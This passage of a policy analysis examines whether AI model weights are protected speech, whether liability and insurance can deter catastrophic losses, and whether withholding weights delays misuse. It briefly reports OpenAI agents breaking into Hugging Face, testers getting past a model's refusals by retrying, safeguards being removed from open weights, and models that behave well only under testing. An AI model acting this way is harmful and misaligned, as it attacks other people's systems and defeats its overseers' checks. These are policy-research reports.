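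Warren's order bound only one magazine and delayed publication by roughly six months. Model weights are harder to rediscover than a bomb design, because a hobbyist cannot derive billions of numbers from library books. Someone without the file would have to steal it or train a comparable model. An order against one developer might therefore last longer than Warren's, but it would not stop a rival with enough computing power. Publicly blocking a model could also confirm to rivals that a dangerous ability was achievable, much as the government's filings confirmed Morland's design.

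### Is source code speech?

The best-known precedent for treating software as speech began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts the case. Export rules required Bernstein to get permission from the State Department before sharing the program, and the department refused to let him share either the program or the academic paper that explained it.

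Bernstein sued and won in the late 1990s, when a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that the First Amendment protected his source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The code was protected even though it could also make a computer do something. The panel expressly did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects object code, the ones and zeros that the machine runs.

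The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled first. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, although other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protected encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

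### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that weights are much more like object code than source code. A programmer can understand a short program by reading it, but even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and say what they mean. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them. You could learn a lot by experimenting with weights, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr has pointed out that this is true of everything. Taking a padlock apart may be the best way to learn how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

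Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein develop the argument in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a 2024 California safety bill that never became law. They argue that no human writes the weights, and that a model's answers are not the opinions of its developer or user. A law against releasing models that could help someone make a biological weapon therefore targets what the model does. They say courts should apply intermediate scrutiny at most, which requires a law to serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict speech no more than necessary.

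Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that courts should uphold such regulations only if they serve a compelling interest and are narrowly tailored to it. Language models learn from huge collections of human writing, and developers choose carefully what to include. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that selecting and arranging other people's speech can itself be protected, even if algorithms do much of it. Paradis also rejects the argument that weights are unprotected because people can't read them, since the First Amendment protects the music on a CD even though nobody can read the grooves.

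The CD comparison has a weakness, which Paradis partly acknowledges. A CD player reproduces the song the musicians recorded, whereas a model produces text that its developer never wrote and might disagree with. But Paradis is right that weights can encode a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News would describe politics differently from one trained only on MSNBC, and China's government checks whether models express acceptable ideas.

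The two sides disagree less in practice than this suggests. Salib and his coauthors agree that courts should strike down a law against AI systems criticising the government. Paradis agrees that some laws survive strict scrutiny, especially in national security cases, and that the government has more freedom to regulate dangerous uses. Under either approach, a rule against releasing models that demonstrably help people make weapons would have a fair chance of surviving in court, but a rule covering every model above a certain size would be more likely to be struck down because it would catch many harmless models. Accurate tests of which models are dangerous would therefore help a regulator defend its rules in court, as well as restrict fewer harmless models.

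Lawyers disagree about which part of an AI system deserves more First Amendment protection. Paradis would protect weights more strongly than algorithms, while *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends protecting model outputs, partly because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Salib replies in a law review article that these outputs should get only the weaker protection courts give tools for speech, such as loudspeakers.

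### A licence with speech safeguards

Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should therefore include First Amendment protections from the start. Such a law would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights were speech. If Congress passed an ordinary licensing law and a court struck it down, developers could publish whatever weights they liked until Congress passed another, and nobody could recall those weights. Congress may also face limits on other legal grounds. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models.

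In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship. A censor had to either approve a film or go to court to ban it within a short, fixed time. The censor also had to prove that the law did not protect the film, and the court had to decide quickly.

Applying the same rules to model weights would make delay and doubt favor the developer. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased while the regulator decides, and supporters of restriction want the developer to prove that its model is safe. Under the film rules, the regulator would have to prove that the model was dangerous before a deadline. That would protect developers from officials who never answer, but a regulator that ran out of time could lose its only chance to stop an irreversible release. A longer deadline would reduce that danger but would also hold back safe models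 for longer.

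## Can liability deter a loss larger than the developer can pay?

If courts limit the government's power to stop developers from publishing model weights, liability may become the main legal reason for developers to be careful. But a developer cannot pay more than it owns, and the worst AI losses could exceed any company's assets. Whether liability would still deter carelessness depends on how much the developer has to lose, what precautions cost and how much they reduce the danger.

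### How much a developer must have to lose

A developer whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause may skip worthwhile precautions, as developer B did in the earlier example. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how an injurer's care depends on its assets.

Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing a loss of $100 million. The developer could cut the chance to 2% by spending $3 million on longer testing. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $2 million, so the testing is worth its cost.

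Now suppose the developer owns *y* million dollars, which is less than 100. Under strict liability, it expects to pay 0.10*y* if it skips the tests. If it runs them, it pays 3 for the tests and expects to pay 0.02*y* in damages. It will run them only if

*y* > 3 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = 37.5

Under negligence, a developer that ran the tests owes nothing even if the loss happens. The tests therefore save it the whole 0.10*y*, and it will run them if

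*y* > 3 ÷ 0.10 = 30

| What the developer owns | Damages it expects to save by testing, strict liability | Damages it expects to save by testing, negligence | When it spends $3 million on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1.6 million | $2 million | Never |
| $33 million | $2.64 million | $3.3 million | Under negligence only |
| $50 million | $4 million | $5 million | Under both rules |

A developer with $33 million is therefore careless under strict liability and careful under negligence. But this advantage of negligence depends on how courts treat causation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a careless injurer may avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. In the example, testing would still have left a 2% chance of the loss, so a careless developer might have to pay for only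 the other 8%. The threshold under negligence would then be $37.5 million, the same as under strict liability. A court that could not tell avoidable losses from unavoidable ones might make the developer pay for all of them, returning the threshold to $30 million.

Neither rule leads the developer with $33 million to decide correctly whether to release the model at all. A careful release costs $5 million in total, with $3 million for tests and $2 million in expected harm. Under negligence the developer bears only the $3 million, so it would release the model for a gain of $4 million. Under strict liability it would release the model for the same gain without running the tests, because it expects to pay only $3.3 million of the $10 million in expected harm.

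Strict liability gives a developer a financial reason to take a precaution only if its assets are at least equal to the cost of the precaution divided by the resulting fall in the probability of harm. Once the potential loss exceeds the developer's assets, a larger loss does not change this threshold. Even a fairly small company therefore has reason to take cheap precautions against likely accidents. Rare catastrophes are much harder to deter. In Weil's example, a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. If the developer could remove that danger for $300 million, liability after the catastrophe would give it a financial reason to do so only if it had at least $3 trillion to lose.

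Only a few companies have ever been worth that much, and most AI developers are worth far less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic might go public at a valuation above $1 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would save only $100 million in expected damages by spending the $300 million. It might save even less, because much of its value would probably disappear in a catastrophe before a court ordered it to pay. Leading developers can still pay for most ordinary accidents, so they are judgment-proof only for the largest losses. A start-up that fine-tunes and publishes someone else's model could be judgment-proof for a much smaller loss.

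### Precautions that make a loss smaller

Some precautions, such as keeping a model hosted, reduce the size of a loss instead of its probability. The provider of a hosted model can switch it off before the harm spreads. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that under strict liability an injurer with too few assets will take no precautions of this kind.

Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% whether a developer hosts its model or publishes the weights. By hosting, it would forgo $3 million of business but limit the harm from an accident to $20 million instead of $100 million. Expected harm would again fall from $10 million to $2 million. Under strict liability, a developer that hosts the model expects to lose $5 million, $3 million in business and $2 million in damages. If it publishes the weights, it expects to pay 10% of what it owns. It will therefore host the model only if it owns at least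 $50 million.

This is higher than the $37.5 million that made testing worthwhile. A developer with $45 million would pay for the longer tests but would still publish the weights, because most of the harm that hosting prevents is harm it could never have paid for. This is one way irreversibility weakens liability, because a developer that would go bankrupt anyway gains little from being able to stop the harm early.

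Negligence would deter better here, because a developer with more than $30 million would host the model to avoid liability. But this works only if courts treat publishing the weights as careless, and Weil expects they won't examine that decision.

### When nobody can find the defendant

Liability can also fail when there is plenty of money to pay. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to defraud a pensioner. The pensioner may never find out who did it. The original developer is easier to find, but the pensioner may be unable to show which model the fraudster used, and the developer can argue that the user's changes and crime caused the loss. Economists call this the disappearing defendant problem.

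Bankruptcy caps what an injurer pays, while a "disappearing defendant", one that sometimes escapes liability, pays only a fraction of the harm on average. A developer with $25 million has the right incentive to prevent a $10 million accident, because it would pay in full. If courts hold a developer liable in only one case out of four, it has too little incentive to prevent accidents of any size, however much money it has.

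The usual remedy for disappearing defendants is to divide the damages by the chance of liability. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion faces the original choice about testing, but courts would hold it liable for only one loss in four. Testing then saves it $2 million instead of $8 million, which is less than the $3 million the tests cost, so it does not run them. If courts charged it $400 million for each $100 million loss, testing would save it the full $8 million, and it would run the tests.

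The multiplier fails if the developer owns only $100 million. It could pay for the loss itself but would have nothing left for the extra $300 million. Testing would still save it just $2 million, however large the award. Testing would be worthwhile only if the developer had at least $150 million to lose and courts awarded at least that much. If the chance of liability were 1 in 100, the developer would need $3.75 billion. Weil's punitive damages have the same limit because they also rely on large awards in a few cases.

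Better evidence can help in cases where larger awards can't. A hosted model's usage records may identify the customer who misused it, and a legal presumption about causation can help a victim who has no such records. Neither helps the pensioner much, because the developer has no records of how people use downloaded copies, and a presumption is little use when the pensioner can't identify the developer.

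In the extreme case, human extinction, nobody survives to sue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. The chance of paying damages after such a loss is zero, so no damages multiplier can correct for it. Compulsory insurance would not help either, since an insurer has no reason to charge for a claim that nobody could make. The developer's managers would also die, which gives them a strong reason to be careful but does not make them take everyone else's lives into account. A payment can deter this kind of loss only if it is due beforehand, as a tax on risky releases would be.

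### Making sure somebody can pay

A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they release a powerful model. In the testing example, a minimum of $37.5 million would make every developer careful, even though the possible loss is $100 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that the best minimum is always below the possible harm, because a higher one keeps out too many people whose activity does more good than harm.

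His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage, but is so unlikely to have an accident that the expected harm is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who was willing to pay the $100,000. For AI, a high minimum would exclude universities and start-ups, including some with useful and fairly safe models. It also would not make the companies that met the minimum more careful.

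Compulsory insurance would let smaller developers take part. Few would buy enough cover voluntarily, because someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim spends 70% of the premium on harm they could never have paid for. If the law requires them to buy it, the effect on safety depends on how well the insurer can observe their precautions.

Suppose every developer in the testing example must insure against the full $100 million loss. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $10 million for a developer that skips the tests and $2 million for one that runs them. If the insurer can tell whether a developer ran the tests, spending $3 million on them saves $8 million in premiums, so even a developer with only $6 million will run them. If the insurer can't tell, it charges the same premium to both, and developers have no reason to test. A developer with $50 million, which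 would have run the tests without insurance, now skips them because the insurer pays for the whole loss.

Shavell illustrates this with a nuclear power company. An insurer can easily check whether the company has installed a safety device, but may not know how well it trains its operators. An AI insurer could similarly confirm that a developer monitors its customers' accounts and hires outside testers, but would find it harder to judge whether the tests would expose a model that behaves well only during testing. Insurance therefore seems more promising for routine security than for a new and poorly understood danger.

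Another option is to require a developer to deposit a bond before a release and forfeit it if harm follows. Companies can sometimes move assets out of a court's reach, but they could not move money they had already deposited. For a hosted model, the government could return the bond some time after the developer retired the model, but a developer cannot retire weights it has published. If the government returned the bond after five years, it would not cover later harm. If the government kept it forever, the developer would in effect pay a fee to publish, whether or not harm followed.

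The law can also extend liability to parent companies and others who have assets and some control over the injurer, as Shavell suggests. An investor that could be held liable might insist on better tests, provided it could judge them. Criminal penalties can deter people who own almost nothing, such as an anonymous fine-tuner, but the police still have to identify them.

Finally, a government can promise to pay whatever private insurers cannot. This would compensate victims, but it would make developers careful only if the government charged them for the protection and charged careless ones more. Tran also questions whether the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good.

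### The nuclear precedent

The United States has had a scheme of this kind for nuclear power since 1957. The Price-Anderson Act limits what the owners of nuclear plants can owe the public after an accident, which helped to attract private investment, and makes the industry share the cost up to that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for 2025:

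| Source of money | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The owner of the site, through annual premiums | $500 million |
| Shared payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge, if needed | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Further relief | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

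The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total before the surcharge at $15.5 billion. With the surcharge it is a little over $16 billion. Owners pay most of this money only after an accident, rather than into a fund beforehand. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its private insurance in 2025. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065.

The scheme worked well after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This was about half of the $140 million of private cover available, so the accident did not test whether the scheme could handle a much larger one.

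Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy because the public bears any loss above it and reactor owners pay nothing for that protection. Defenders reply that the industry funds the $16 billion itself, and that a bankrupt owner could not have paid much more anyway. Both arguments have some force, but the size of any subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. Suppose an accident did $116 billion of damage, leaving $100 billion uncovered. If the yearly chance at each reactor were one in a million, the expected uncovered loss would be $100,000 a year per reactor. If it were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $10 million, several times the average insurance premium for a whole site. Experts disagree even more about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the subsidy from a similar limit for AI developers would be even harder to estimate.

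Price-Anderson is also better at compensating victims than at deterring carelessness, because after an accident a careless owner makes the same shared payment per reactor as a careful one. Each owner still has a reason to press the others to be safe, since it could owe $158 million per reactor for another owner's mistake. The scheme also relies on the government to license plants and enforce safety rules, so it is not an example of liability replacing preventive control.

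A pool of AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear industry's. With five members, each would have to promise about $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, which the richest developers might be able to afford. The nuclear scheme covers some incidents caused by theft or sabotage, so an AI version could cover harm from stolen weights. It could also cover harm from published weights if their developer belonged to the pool, but it could not collect from everyone who later altered and republished them.

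### What insurers have done

Compulsory insurance also needs insurers that are willing to sell it. Insurance Journal (2025) carried a report in October that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. One source said the figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what the company might need. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. This might help the company pay a claim promptly, but it would not increase the total amount the company had to lose.

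Since January 2026, US insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes only injury or damage from a business's products and completed work.

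Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use ISO's generative AI exclusions or their own equivalents. By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states, though these records do not show how many customers have lost cover. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) reports that state-approved insurers offered no product to replace the excluded cover.

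The insurance exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, such as a builder whose AI tool gives bad safety advice, rather than the companies that train models. Losing cover may make a builder with plenty of assets more careful, but it may not have that effect on a builder with few assets, and an injured worker or neighbour could then be left without compensation.

Not all insurers have withdrawn, however. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most policies still do not mention AI, so customers and insurers are left to argue after a claim about whether it is covered. Tran notes that some large insurers are trying out policies for losses from chatbot errors. Exclusions can also exist alongside a specialised market. Ordinary American property and liability policies, for example, exclude nuclear accidents because a separate pool covers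 them. But that pool depends on a law that limits liability and makes reactor owners contribute, and there is no such law for AI.

In October 2026, Anthropic warned in the filing for its planned share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance had not paid all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a large loss but far short of a catastrophe.

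### Does liability make people more careful?

All these thresholds assume that people respond to the prospect of paying. Some of the best evidence comes from driving, where accidents are common enough to measure the effect. Shavell cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who compared traffic deaths across American states between 1970 and 1998. Many states in that period made car insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault laws, which limit drivers' right to sue each other. Cohen and Dehejia found that wider insurance coverage and no-fault laws both led to more deaths.

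This supports both parts of Shavell's theory, that people take less care when they expect to pay less and that insurance can make the problem worse when insurers can't see how customers behave. Liability mattered even to drivers, who already risk their own lives by driving badly. But the study is only indirect evidence about AI developers, because a company can calculate its legal risks more carefully than a driver can and may worry more about its reputation.

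The most useful evidence on whether liability deters AI developers would come from a law that increased liability for some of them but not others. If liability works, we would expect the affected developers to test for longer, delay more releases or publish fewer weights than other developers, and those with more assets to change more. If developers with almost no assets changed just as much as wealthy ones, something else, such as bad publicity, would be a more likely explanation.

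European countries are adopting the new EU product liability rules unevenly, but a developer that sells the same model in every country will probably choose one set of precautions for all of them. Comparing countries would therefore show more about how liability affects local companies that build products on these models than about how it affects the developers.

Compulsory insurance would look much more promising if insurers charged less for models with better safeguards and developers added safeguards to get the discount. If every developer paid about the same whatever precautions it took, insurance might compensate victims but would probably make developers less careful.

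Researchers would still learn little about rare catastrophes from evidence of this kind. To know whether liability could deter one, they would need to know how much the developer could lose, how much the precaution costs and how far it reduces the chance of disaster. Company accounts can help with the first two. Nobody can yet measure the third reliably, and for a very rare disaster a small error in that estimate can change the potential loss needed to justify the precaution by trillions of dollars.

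## Does withholding a model prevent misuse or only delay it?

Withholding a model altogether is the most drastic precaution a developer can take, but it prevents misuse only if would-be attackers can't get the same ability another way. If they can steal the weights or download a rival model a few months later, withholding only delays them. It also delays people who would have used the model for defence, such as a hospital's security team, and they may have to wait longer than the attackers.

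Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when that delay is worth having. A developer already has a model that would help both attackers and defenders, and chooses one of four policies:

- Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model or admits only approved users.
- With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the developer publishes the weights later.
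- With safeguarded open weights, the developer publishes at once, but the model refuses harmful requests unless someone removes its safeguards.
- With minimally restricted open weights, the developer publishes at once and adds few safeguards.

Three groups might use the model. Skilled adversaries, such as a hostile state's hackers, can look for a substitute if they can't get the original. Opportunistic misusers act only when a capable model is easy to get. Defenders range from large companies to the volunteers who maintain free software.

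### Who waits longest

Under controlled access, skilled adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. Commey gives each group a yearly rate λ, which makes its average wait 1/λ years. The expected time a group spends with the capability is then

*A* = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

where ρ is a discount rate that makes later years count for less. Commey sets ρ at 0.35, so access two years from now counts about half as much as access today. If the developer published the weights at once, everyone would have access from the start, which is worth 1/ρ, or 2.86.

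| Group | Rate λ | Average wait for a substitute | Access if the developer withholds the model | Access that publishing would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 2.09 | 0.77 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| People who can't find any substitute | 0 | No end | 0 | 2.86 |

Withholding the model therefore favours skilled adversaries over defenders, because defenders lose more access. But adversaries lose access too, so this alone does not justify publishing. Publishing also carries other risks, because opportunistic misusers have few substitutes and would get nearly all of their access from the published model (last row), and nobody can take the weights back afterwards.

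In other cases, publishing a model would mostly help adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders need eight months. If the model were withheld, 82% of the adversaries would still lack the capability after one year, but only 22% of the defenders would.

How quickly must adversaries find a substitute before withholding stops being worthwhile? In a simplified version of the analysis, there is at most one tipping point:

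λ\* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

θ is the net loss from publishing if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with immediate access. If that harm were 10 and the net loss 6, θ would be 0.6 and λ\* would be 0.525, so publishing would be better if adversaries found a substitute in less than about 1.9 years on average. If the net loss were 9, publishing would be better only if they found one in under four months on average. If the net loss were more than 10, perhaps because of opportunistic misuse, withholding would be better no matter how quickly they found one.

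### Which policy does best

Commey compares the policies by their total welfare:

*W* = discounted benefits − discounted harm − *I*

The term *I* is counted once and covers losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. Harm includes opportunistic misuse and also depends on how far skilled adversaries are ahead of defenders, rising faster as that gap widens.

With Commey's starting values, safeguarded open weights score 0.35 higher than controlled access. Working through the formula shows where the difference comes from:

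| Effect of publishing safeguarded weights | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| Wider benefits, such as privacy and competition | +0.74 |
| Defenders do better against skilled adversaries | +0.59 |
| More opportunistic misuse | −0.60 |
| Cost of irreversibility | −0.38 |
| Total | +0.35 |

The result in the second row depends heavily on how many defenders use the weights. Commey assumes that public release gives defence more than five times the reach of controlled access. If public release gave no extra reach, the gain would fall from 0.59 to about 0.01, and controlled access would beat publishing by 0.23. Publishing would also lose if the penalty for irreversibility were above about 0.73.

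A defender-first window does slightly better than either policy at the starting values. Its best length is 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year limit Commey imposed, so it is not a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of the inputs, and repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Score at the starting values | How often it is best, main ranges | How often it is best, wide ranges |
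|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Controlled access was best only 7.7% of the time in the narrow ranges, but its share more than quadrupled when Commey allowed more extreme values. Commey chose all these values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so 43.6% is not the probability that a developer should publish.

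The calculations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. In the main ranges, controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in its lowest quarter and 38.2% when it was in its highest. The speed of adversaries relative to defenders made less difference, with controlled access best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. The number of less capable people who would misuse a model may matter more than whether China or a criminal gang will soon have a similar one, which people who argue about release often concentrate on.

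Commey kept the discount rate fixed at 0.35, which is high for a question about permanent consequences. At that rate, harm ten years from now counts 3% as much as the same harm today. The separate cost *I* can offset this, but someone has to choose its size, so the analysis can't determine how much weight irreversibility deserves.

The discount rate matters even if a hostile state already has an equally good model. Withholding the model would not hinder that state, but it may still stop opportunists. Suppose publishing would cause a one-time, irreversible loss of 10. At a discount rate of 0.35, the yearly benefits would have to exceed the yearly harm from extra misuse by at least 3.5 to justify publishing. At a rate of 0.05, a surplus of 0.5 would be enough, because benefits in later years would count for more.

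### Giving defenders a head start

Giving defenders early access to a model works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If a security team uses the model to find a flaw, its customers stay exposed until someone writes, tests and installs a fix.

If defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

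[μ / (μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is again the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. Commey gives an example with μ = 0.5, λ = 4 and a one-year window. Defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, so the chance of success is only 0.11. Extending the window forever would barely help, because the adversaries usually win the race anyway. If defenders needed two months on average instead of two years, a one-year window would succeed 60% of the time.

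Defenders need about five months under Commey's starting values. With those values, a one-year window would succeed 70% of the time and a 30-day window only 18%. Thirty days is the longest early access the US government can get under President Trump's June order. That may be long enough to test a model, but is probably too short to fix many of the flaws the model finds.

Commey's formula describes a single representative defender, and it leaves out faulty fixes and leaks from people with early access. A wider window protects more systems but creates more opportunities for a leak. Commey would therefore tie the public release to milestones, such as tested fixes and the number of systems protected, instead of to a date.

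The United States began to build part of such a system in July 2026. The White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government and companies collect software flaws found with AI, check them, and send the most urgent to the people who can fix them. The clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank reports, but the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws or how much harm this prevented. Without them, nobody can tell whether early access has reduced harm.

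Controlled access can also hinder defenders in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

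Open weights helped in this case, but the team might have done just as well with a hosted model that had a mode for verified emergency responders. A government could also give important defenders copies of a model without publishing it. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having one's own tested model as a fallback.

### What GPT-2's staged release bought

OpenAI tried a slow release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the weights of the largest version in November, 264 days after announcing the model.

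The capability stayed exclusive to OpenAI for only about six months of the delay. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding its model, two recent graduate students from Brown University published a similar one that they had trained themselves and that anyone could download.

The staged release of GPT-2 gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study how convincing its text was and how well software could detect it. In November 2019, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does not show that the delay prevented any, since people might have had little interest in misusing GPT-2 from the start. The episode is better evidence that a planned nine-month delay may last only six months, because others can release a similar model first.

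Later developers have mostly published their weights sooner. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, as did DeepSeek with R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The delay gave outside testers eleven days to examine the model while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. It gave defenders no head start, because anyone could use the hosted version.

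### How far open models lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has estimated how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of leading hosted models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put it at six to ten months.

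AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate tasks five times each, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model that was seven months older. AISI treats this test as weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks.

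The open models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

These results suggest that withholding a leading model's weights delays misuse by months rather than years when the attacker can use an open model. The delay of four to seven months is close to the five months that defenders need on average in Commey's starting values, so many of them would still be working on their defences when an open substitute arrived.

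Attackers may wait longer or shorter than the lag. Downloading Kimi K3 is easy, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, which puts the full model out of reach for most opportunists and many hospitals. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-protected company. However, a thief could get the original weights with no lag.

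The lag could also grow or shrink. In April 2026, two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would match those jumps as quickly. Its estimate also covers only hacking and predates newer open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general lag of four to eight months based on outside data, but that figure may be wrong for biology or any other particular danger.

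### Theft and distillation

Attackers can use several routes at once, and if the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose skilled adversaries have a yearly rate of 0.45 from rival open releases, 0.40 from copying a hosted model's abilities and 0.10 from theft. This split is invented, but the total of 0.95 is Commey's starting value and means an average wait of 1.05 years. Perfect security against theft would extend the wait only to about 1.2 years. Removing rival releases as well would extend it to 2.5 years. A developer therefore gains little from closing one route when faster ones stay open.

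Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, so the rate of theft is especially hard to estimate. It may also differ greatly between developers.

In distillation, a company sends a hosted model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that it learns to produce similar ones. The company doesn't need the original weights. Keeping a model hosted therefore prevents people from copying the weights, but doesn't fully prevent them from copying what the model can do.

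In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. How much distillation contributed to their progress is unclear. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

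A provider can fight distillation by checking customers' identities, limiting how much they use the model and closing suspicious accounts. These measures may slow the copying, but the provider can't take back answers a rival has already collected. If even a rough copy would be dangerous, the developer may have to withhold hosted access as well as the weights.

### Where export controls can still work

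An export control requires a company to get a government's permission before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. It works by stopping transfers to people who don't have the technology, so it can't restrict access to a model's weights once anyone can download them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

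US export controls have long exempted published technology, meaning technology that the public can get and pass on without restriction. The Biden administration kept this exemption in its rule controlling the weights of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A LessWrong post on model release policies argues that the exemption made the rule largely symbolic, since every open-weight model qualified for it automatically. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply.

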